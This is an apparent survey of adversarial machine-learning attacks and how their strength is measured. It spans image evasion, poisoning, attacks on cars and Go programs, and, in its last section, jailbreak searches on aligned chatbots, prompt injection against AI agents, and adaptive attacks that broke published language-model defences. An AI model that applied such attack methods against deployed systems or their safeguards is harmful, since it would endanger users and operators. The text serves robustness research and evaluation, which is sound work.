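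optimality = (ρ₀·ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀·ε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

For example, suppose the model classifies four images correctly and the pool's best changes to them are 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness steps. Then ε₀ is 4 and A* is the average, 2.5. An attack that needs 1, 2, 4 and 6 steps has an area of 2.75, because the formula counts the 6 as 4. Its score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83 percent, although its average change is 30 percent larger than the pool's.

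Suppose the true smallest changes are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 steps, and every attack in the pool has missed them. The pool's best result still scores 100 percent, because the formula compares it with itself. It would score 33 percent if measured against the true smallest changes.

### What the pools have found

AttackBench compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the model per image. No attack matched the frontier in every setting. On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 97.6 percent under the ℓ∞ norm and 98.4 percent under ℓ0, but only about 93 percent under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

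Scores varied far more between versions of the same attack than between the best attacks. One version of APGD, the improved PGD that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9 percent under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored about 26 percent. The second version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, two versions of APGD scored 97 and 39.1 percent, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that their default loss functions differed. A researcher who picks the wrong library can therefore lose far more than the few percent that separate a good pool from the true minimum in UG100.

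Scionis and colleagues asked how few passes through the model a small group of attacks needs to come close to the frontier. Starting with an empty group, their program repeatedly adds either a new attack or extra steps for one already chosen, picking whichever raises the average score most per additional pass. They used this greedy procedure because trying all combinations would take far too long, but it may miss the best one. They built the groups on 17 published defences and tested them on 13 others.

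| Norm | Average score of the group, 12,000 passes | Defences on which it matched or beat AutoAttack's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |

The scores on the 13 unfamiliar defences were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the first 17, so the program's choices also worked on models it had not been fitted to. But a score above 99 percent means only that the small group of attacks does nearly as well as the pool it was chosen from. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the group on average. On 1,000 images, it reduced one ImageNet model to 32.2 percent accuracy, while the group left it at 33.1 percent and so missed errors on at least nine images.

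*Adversarial Frontiers* also shows why testing at a single budget can mislead. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places, so a defence that looks best at the standard budget may do badly at a larger one.

The paper draws too strong a conclusion from comparing two defences. It suggests that a developer can reject a new defence early if an attack using little computation already puts the defence's curve below the full result for an older one. More computation can only lower the new defence's curve, so it would stay below the older one's in this test. This does not show that the new defence is less robust at every budget, as Scionis and colleagues conclude, because the older defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further than the new one's.

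They are more careful about the frontier itself, which they call an empirical estimate. Their pool contains only gradient attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully test defences that mask gradients. Adding more gradient attacks might hardly change the frontier for such a defence, even if its true robustness were zero.

UG100 can connect the two measurements for small networks because it records both the true minimum and the results of a pool of attacks. The shortfall of a few percent found in UG100 may also hold for the large networks in AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers*, but nobody has a comparable record to confirm it.

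### Poisoning without the nested search

Poisoning attacks are a harder problem because measuring the effect of each poisoned point requires retraining the model. Cinà, Vascon and colleagues asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attacker needs to solve this nested problem to poison a linear classifier.

Their attack, BetaPoisoning, ignores the classifier. The attacker picks one class as the target, looks for the place where examples of that class are most common, and puts a point there with a different label:

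maximise P(x_p | y_t) over permitted points x_p

In this formula, x_p is the poisoned point and y_t is the target class. The attacker estimates the density P from a sample of similar data by counting the examples of the class near x_p, with closer ones counting for more. To shorten the search, the attack builds each poisoned point as a weighted mixture of a few real examples and adjusts only the weights. It never trains the classifier and needs no access to its training data.

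The researchers tested the simple attack on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of MNIST digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They compared it with attacks that solved the nested problem by following gradients. With up to a fifth of the training set poisoned, the simple attack reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks did, and sometimes more when the classifier was free to fit its training data closely. It also took much less computation.

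In a two-dimensional example, the density attack and the nested attack put their points in quite different places. The density attack's position is also far from the best one for a single point, as shown on a map of the nested objective. The number of points may explain its success, since the experiments added as many as 100. The best position for one point need not be the best for a hundred, and it is hard to fit a straight boundary to many mislabelled points clustered in the middle of a class.

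The comparison shows that the more computationally intensive method was unnecessary for these classifiers. Both attacks may still have fallen far short of the worst possible damage, because the nested attacks are also heuristic and may stop at a local optimum. No solver computed the true maximum here, whereas MIPVerify had computed the true minimum for UG100.

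## 2016 to 2026: trying attacks on systems in use

An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a car can put a sticker on the sign, drive the car past it, and see what the car does. Nobody can compute the smallest sticker that would work, because the attacker usually can't see the car's model, and the model would probably be too large for a solver anyway.

An attacker can test a sticker on the system in use instead of proving that it will work. A printer, daylight, a lens and cropping software all affect the sticker's image before it reaches the model, and other software then acts on the model's answer. A proof about the model covers only one of these stages, while a trial covers them all, including any the attacker doesn't know about. If the sticker's effect survives each of four independent stages 80 percent of the time, it survives all four about 41 percent of the time. The stages may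 not be independent, and there may be a fifth, but the attacker can skip the calculation and count how often the sticker works.

The defender can't take this shortcut, because a failed trial doesn't show whether untried stickers would also fail. Researchers tested a poisoning attack on a real spam filter, SpamBayes, in 2008. From 2016 on, researchers also tried evasion attacks on online services, cars and a Go program.

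### Copying a model through its answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked image classifiers that ran on the servers of Amazon, Google and MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning online. Their attacker saw only the label the service gave each image and had no large training set. Biggio and colleagues had already trained a substitute for a PDF detector on real files. Papernot and colleagues added a way to make a substitute's training data from a handful of images and the service's answers.

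1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit them to the service and record the labels.
3. Train a substitute model on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step, λ, in the direction that raises the substitute's output for the label the service gave.
5. Go back to step 2 with the enlarged set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.
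6. Attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and submit the resulting images to the service.

Step 4 is itself a heuristic. It chooses queries along directions in which the substitute's output changes, on the theory that the attacker needs more labels there to locate the boundary. When Papernot and colleagues chose queries with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. For longer runs, the researchers generated new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, which reduced the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

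With a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial digits when the attack started from 150 standard test images, and 78.72 percent when it started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. With logistic regression as the substitute, the rates after only 800 queries were 96.19 percent for Amazon's model and 88.94 percent for Google's. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps to explain its higher rate. But *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also describes transfer between different types of classifier.

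The two substitutes that Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind classified 81 and 67 percent of unaltered digit test images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for MetaMind's own model. An inaccurate substitute can still be useful, because the attack only needs its gradients to point in roughly the same directions as the target's. The researchers found that the two sets of gradients were correlated.

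These were the first properly blind tests, since the researchers did not know how the services trained their models. But they were not yet attacks on a product, because Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the digits and ordered the models for their own accounts. The budget of 0.3 was also large, almost a third of the full brightness range. The success rates include digits that the models would have misread anyway, about 5 percent at MetaMind and 8 percent at the other two. On a traffic-sign model that the researchers trained themselves, the same budget gave a success rate of 64 to 69 percent.

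The substitute also got around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit model against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. A direct attack using the model's own gradients succeeded 10 percent of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 39 percent of the time. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Training with a budget of 0.3 did defend against this attack, reducing the success rate of the substitute's examples to 1.3 percent.

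### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also send every guess to the target instead of using a substitute. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can use SPSA or Square Attack, which need no gradients from the model. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it toward the input they want, keeping each step that preserves the error. Lowd and Meek used the same approach to search for a short list of word changes.

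A query-only search needs many queries, which a service can charge for, limit or notice. A search that uses 1,000 queries on each of 10,000 images sends ten million. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to build a substitute for Amazon's model, then made 10,000 adversarial images without querying it again. But a query-only search measures the target itself, so it doesn't depend on how well a substitute resembles the target.

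*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) applied this kind of search to Google Cloud Vision, which Google trains on its own data and sells ready to use. According to the paper, the 2016 experiment tested a different Google service, which customers trained with their own data. Cloud Vision was therefore closer to a system that a real attacker might face.

### Printed photographs and moving cars

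In all these attacks, the attacker gives the model an image file and controls every pixel. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin and colleagues, tested whether attacks still work without that control. They printed ordinary and adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically, and gave them to a classifier. A large share of the adversarial images still fooled it. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), images made with the single-step fast gradient sign method were the most likely to keep working after being printed and photographed.

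Kurakin and colleagues tested under easy conditions. They worked in normal indoor lighting and held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, though they did not carefully control the light or the distance. A car sees a sign from many distances and angles within a few seconds. Lu and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that adversarial examples were no concern for object detection in self-driving cars, since a change that works in one view would lose its effect in the next.

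Two groups replied by building the changing view into the search, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts. Eykholt and colleagues made altered road signs that fooled classifiers at a high rate in drive-by tests, and Athalye and colleagues printed adversarial objects in three dimensions. Both optimised over many views at once. In general form the attacker's problem becomes:

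maximise the average of L(t(x + δ), y) over many views t

Each t turns the altered object into the picture a camera would take from some distance and angle and in some light. The attacker averages the score over these pictures, and the same kind of averaging later defeated the randomised defences. Suppose the model is right when its score is positive. One pattern lowers the score to −3 from straight ahead but leaves it at 2 from the left and from the right. Another lowers it to −0.5 in all three views. An attacker who considers only the front view prefers the first pattern, but its average score is 0.33 and the second's is −0.5, so an attacker who averages picks the second, which fools the model in all three views.

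The reply shows that Lu and colleagues were wrong to treat fading as a general property of adversarial examples. They had seen it only in examples optimised for a single view. But the stickers on the road signs were plainly visible, so the reply does not settle whether a change that people would overlook can also work across different views.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to that question by repeating the printing experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps. This time printing destroyed the changes made by the ordinary fast gradient sign method and by PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The paper then computed the loss from the model's output on the printed and photographed image, but computed the gradient as if the printing step were absent, much as BPDA does for a defence that compresses images. In many cases accuracy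 on the photographs fell to zero. The same images were weak attacks when given to the classifier as digital files, because the search had fitted them to the printer and the camera.

The first half of this result conflicts with the 2016 result. The 2024 experiment used only six images and different equipment, so the contrast doesn't show how often ordinary changes survive printing, but it suggests that an attacker who leaves a stage out of the search depends on luck at that stage.

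### Published attacks on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in one car under real driving conditions, even though the researchers had no access to the system's model. Later papers also tested one vehicle each, so these tests don't establish whether the attacks work on cars in general.

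Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and that had already transferred between research models. None of the three had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They used two substitute detectors to make stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, then drove toward the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five car-and-sign pairs. With three attacks and two substitute detectors, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

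Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The average success rate over all combinations was 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent when the original papers transferred the attacks between research models. Transfer between research models was a poor guide to transfer to these products. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed every time, while one with a published rate of 18.9 percent produced one of the two successes.

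To find the reason, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars keep detected signs in memory, which earlier attackers had not modelled. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Such a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

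If there are n such moments, the attack works with probability p at each, and the moments are independent, then:

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, an attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding a sign at each moment has only a 35 percent chance of hiding it from the car at all ten. An attack with a 10 percent chance of creating a false sign at each moment has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues used measures of this kind to rescore earlier attacks. Some with published success rates of 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

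The memory is a good reason to distrust success rates averaged over single frames, but it doesn't explain the failures on the road as well. The car without a memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that missed the stop sign had a memory. Most of the attacks may have failed because the stickers never fooled the cars' detectors.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and used a single car model to represent each brand. Their results differ from car to car and even between two signs on the same car.

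### Beating a Go program that nobody can solve

In the board game Go, the attacker needs no perturbation budget, because any legal move is allowed. An exact solution would be the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute that strategy, but researchers can test a candidate strategy by playing a thousand games and counting the wins.

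Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters or gradients. The attacking program started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo, then played stronger ones as it began to win.

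The first attacker it produced won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

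The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the previous move. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play far better than any human. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

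The attacking program plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way, so the attack was not a quirk of one test set-up. The method worked better against other programs when people used it than when the attacking program did. The attacking program won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

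People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Ordinary use had not tested the system against an attacker who was looking for them.

### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of training games, initially 0.08 percent. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits.

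In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The older type of network combines information from small patches of the board, and they wanted to test whether this might have caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

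| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Games the new attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some form of the ring. The variants look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to answer, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. A fifth attacker instead got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, which brought a dead group back to life. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

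The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They suggest that training against enough attacks might eventually make a program safe, and that the limit is the computation needed to find those attacks.

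In 2026 KataGo released new transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they analyze games better and misread complicated fights less often. But strength in ordinary games is only weak evidence that they resist the ring attack, because the older KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack beat it.

### What real attackers do

The researchers who attacked KataGo and the cars went to a good deal of trouble, but a criminal may have an easier way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because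 the wind also blows signs down.

Gilmer and colleagues examined the situations that papers on defences used to justify their work, and could not find one convincing case in which an attacker needed to make a change to the input that nobody could notice. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers build their images from scratch. Malware writers can change anything as long as the program still works.

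In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI failures and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise websites that imitate others to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

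They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third case, Facebook's spam filter, has several layers. The first layers block attacks that need many queries, and the verdict is delayed, which makes it hard for attackers to learn from. A phishing page that passes every filter must still deceive a person. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang studied this step separately in two experiments with 470 participants.

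The evidence in the 2023 paper does not fully support its title. On their closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would aim to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and such a page would not have been in the sample. An incident database likewise contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

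Later papers repeat the finding more often than they add to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), both about programs that watch network traffic for break-ins, cite it to support their own arguments. The second adds reasons specific to these programs, namely that outsiders can't see the model or easily query it, and that the measurements it uses constrain one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases and found that academics had staged some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

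*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, argues that optimisation lets an attacker produce adversarial examples automatically and in large numbers, which a human expert cannot do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker can run the search without gradients. The attack in that paper uses gradients to pick out promising changes, tests some of them, and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the changes at random and do the rest in the same way. The paper also reports that testing more candidates per step soon brought little extra success, because the gradient had already singled out the important ones. A random search would probably need more trials because it lacks this guidance.

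At the 2022 seminar that led to the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess." The dispute is narrower than it looks, because an experienced phisher who tries an old trick and sees whether the page gets through is also carrying out a heuristic attack, guided by experience instead of a gradient. Few attackers have so far been seen to need a more elaborate search, which gives companies good reason to deal with simple tricks first. This doesn't show that their systems are safe from such a search.

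### Counting successes and failures

One success on a real system proves that the system has a weakness, but a few trials give a poor estimate of how often the attack works. The car that missed the stop sign did so in all three runs, which Wang, Xie and colleagues report as a success rate of 100 percent. An attack that works only 37 percent of the time would also succeed three times in a row in about one case in twenty. An attack that works 63 percent of the time would fail three times in a row equally often, so some of the 28 combinations that never worked in the tests may sometimes work. All the runs also took place on one roof, in sunshine, at walking pace or slightly faster.

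Longer runs of failures put a tighter upper limit on an attack's likely success rate. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 straight failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 percent, since an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time would have a 4.9 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row.

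The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. When the first attacker lost 1,000 games in a row to the patched KataGo, the rule put its chance of winning a game below 0.3 percent. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won every game against the same patched program playing without search.

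## 2023 to 2026: attacks on text, and attacks written by AI agents

Text is harder to search than images mainly because an attacker can't change a word slightly. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The number of combinations does not explain the difficulty. If an attacker can fill 20 positions with any of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁴. An image of a handwritten digit has about 10³⁷⁴ possible variations even when each pixel can move by only one brightness step, yet gradient attacks still fool image classifiers within seconds.

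An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, and the gradient predicts the effect well because the step is small. In text, the attacker has to replace a whole token with another. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient for those numbers, but the nearest other token may be far away. Suppose that shifting an embedding by e changes the loss by 4e − e², and that the two available replacements lie at e = 1 and e = 5. The slope at 0 is 4, so the gradient predicts that the replacements will raise the loss by 4 and 20, and the attacker picks the second. In fact, the first would raise the loss by 3, while the second lowers it by 5.

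### Replacing one word at a time

Many attacks on text therefore try out replacements and keep the ones that help. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when this works well. Their attacker has a short list of similar words for each word in a document and may change at most m of them:

maximise f(S) over all sets S of at most m words

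f(S) is the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in S. Lei and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard in general by reducing subset-sum to it.

A greedy attacker always makes the change that raises the score f most. This strategy has a guarantee if f is submodular, meaning that changing a given word raises f at least as much now as it would after other words have been changed.

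To see why this is enough, suppose the best m changes would together raise the score by G. At any stage, making all of those changes as well would close whatever gap to G remains. With diminishing returns, at least one of them closes 1/m of the gap on its own, and the greedy attacker picks a change at least that good. After m steps, the share of the gap still open is at most

(1 − 1/m)^m < 1/e ≈ 0.37

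The greedy attacker gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible increase. For five changes, the guarantee is 67 percent.

The guarantee applies only to the score, so the attack can still fail. Suppose there are two labels, the wrong one starts at 10 percent, and the best set of changes would raise it to 60 percent. The greedy attacker is guaranteed at least 63 percent of that 50-point increase. Getting only that minimum would bring the wrong label to about 42 percent, which is too low to change the classifier's answer.

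The condition fails when words matter mainly in combination. Suppose the attacker may change two words. Changing A or B alone adds 1 point, but changing both adds 40. Changing C or D adds 5 points each, regardless of the other changes. The greedy attacker changes C and then D, and gets 10 points when 40 were possible. With other numbers, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two simplified kinds of network. The first processes the text word by word and carries forward a single number. Its weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise ever more slowly, which excludes the ReLU. The second applies filters to windows of neighbouring words, keeps each filter's highest value and adds these values up with non-negative weights. Its windows must not overlap, and no permitted replacement may lower the filters' values. Diminishing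 returns can still fail if the attacker can change two words in one window. For example, if the strongest window scores 5 and another scores 3, two changes worth 2 points each in the weaker window would separately leave the maximum at 5, but together they raise it to 7.

Lei and colleagues attacked two networks that did not meet the theorem's conditions. One carried forward 512 numbers instead of a single number, and the other had random disturbances that the theorem leaves out. On the second network, they compared three searches that used the same lists of replacement words. The table shows how often each search succeeded when it could change up to a fifth of the words.

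| Texts | Gradient alone | Greedy, one word at a time | Five words at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The attack in the last column uses the gradient only to pick five influential words, then tries combinations of replacements for them. It found many errors that the greedy search missed, in roughly a quarter of the time. The random disturbances may explain some of the difference, because they can hide the effect of a single word.

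Beam search is another way to widen a greedy search. It keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), wider beams find better solutions but take longer. None of these methods tries every combination, so they could miss successful attacks. For this reason, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which used a genetic algorithm to recombine 60 candidate texts over 40 rounds, treats the accuracy it measured as an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

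### Searching for solutions known to exist

By 2023 the targets included chatbots, which developers train to avoid harmful output, a process they call alignment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of the leading text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained a chosen toxic phrase. When the attacker controlled 30 tokens, ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat training; 61 percent on a chat model without alignment training; and 8 percent on Vicuna, which had some alignment training. GBDA succeeded 1 percent of the time on Vicuna.

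Alignment training looked like a strong defence by this measure, but the attacks could also have been too weak to find existing errors. To decide between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with a known solution, an idea they took from the planted examples for image models.

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for instance, it almost always writes "Obama".
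2. Put a great many different token sequences in front of the text, up to a million of them, and record how GPT-2 continues each time.
3. Choose a continuation that came up very rarely, about once in a million. An opening bracket before the name, for example, might lead the model to close the bracket instead.
4. Ask the attack to find any sequence that produces this continuation.

The continuations were harmless, since the test only had to measure the search. The attacks controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of the cases and GBDA 3.1 percent. When the researchers gave them ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the figures rose to 30.6 and 9.5 percent. (Brute force scored 100 percent, but only because it had supplied the solutions.)

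If an attack misses nine in ten known solutions, its failure is very weak evidence that no solution exists. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an error of this kind or not. If the attack finds 11 percent of such errors, its failure lowers the probability of an error only from 50 to 47 percent. If it found 95 percent of them, its failure would lower the probability to about 5 percent. Earlier claims of robustness that relied on these attacks therefore had almost no support, although some of them may have been true.

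The exact percentages apply only to GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have required too much computation. No one knows whether harmful outputs are as rare as the continuations in the test. Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than aligned models, so attacks that fail on it are unlikely to do better on them. Their results on Vicuna are consistent with this.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked aligned models that accept pictures as well as text. PGD can adjust a picture's pixels gradually, and it made the models produce the chosen toxic output every time. The attack was allowed to change the picture by any amount, but fairly small changes were enough. Alignment training had therefore not removed the errors from these models. This did not prove that a text attack existed, because a picture can put the model into internal states that no sequence of words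 reaches. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that such an attack existed.

### When the check is also uncertain

An attack on a classifier is hard to find but easy to check, because the label is either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that checking has become hard too for language models, because "harmful" has no formal definition and even people struggle to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

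Attacks on chatbots also have no perturbation budget. In image attacks, the budget kept attackers from changing what the image shows. But a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker may even retrain it. Results are hard to compare when researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can do.

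Most evaluations now use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A judge can also make a defence look safer than it is. Suppose a defence filters out every answer that the judge would label harmful, and one in ten of the remaining answers is harmful in a way that neither detects. The measured success rate of attacks is zero, and better attacks will not change it. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately. Companies change their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

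These difficulties are smaller when the attacker wants a specific action. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A tester can check directly whether the agent sent an unauthorized email, for example. But the number of possible inputs is still unlimited, and the agent may take many steps between reading the material and acting.

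Rando and colleagues are less convincing when they compare text with images. They write that automated attacks on image classifiers "consistently found worst-case attacks" and cite the 2017 comparison with Reluplex, but in that comparison the attack's changes were larger than necessary on average, and sometimes much larger. Their evidence that people still beat automated methods at attacking language models is from 2024, before AI agents began to design attacks.

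They also discuss the opposing view that there has been progress because newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive testing broke twelve published language-model defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

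*AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, found that fixed collections of attacks often make a defence look better than it is. In *AgentDyn* (2026), existing attacks seldom worked on recent models, and attacks designed by hand for the test did only slightly better. The paper concludes that attacks have not kept up with the models and that finding strong ones is an open problem. The models may also have become more robust. As with the earlier results, these trials can't show how much each explanation contributes.

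### Automating the expert's work

If a failed attack means little unless somebody skilled and persistent designed it, the number of such people limits testing. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work for image classifiers in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*.

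The program builds an attack from parts of known attacks. It first looks for layers of the network that it can remove, or replace with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Then it tries combinations of search method, loss function and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, tests these on twice as many images, and repeats. After choosing an attack, it looks for another that works on the images the first one failed to break. This is a greedy search over attacks, each of which is itself a heuristic search over images.

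On 10 of 24 defences, Yao and colleagues' program produced 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. But it could only combine parts that people had put in its library, and Yao and colleagues wrote that fully automated methods could not invent truly new attacks.

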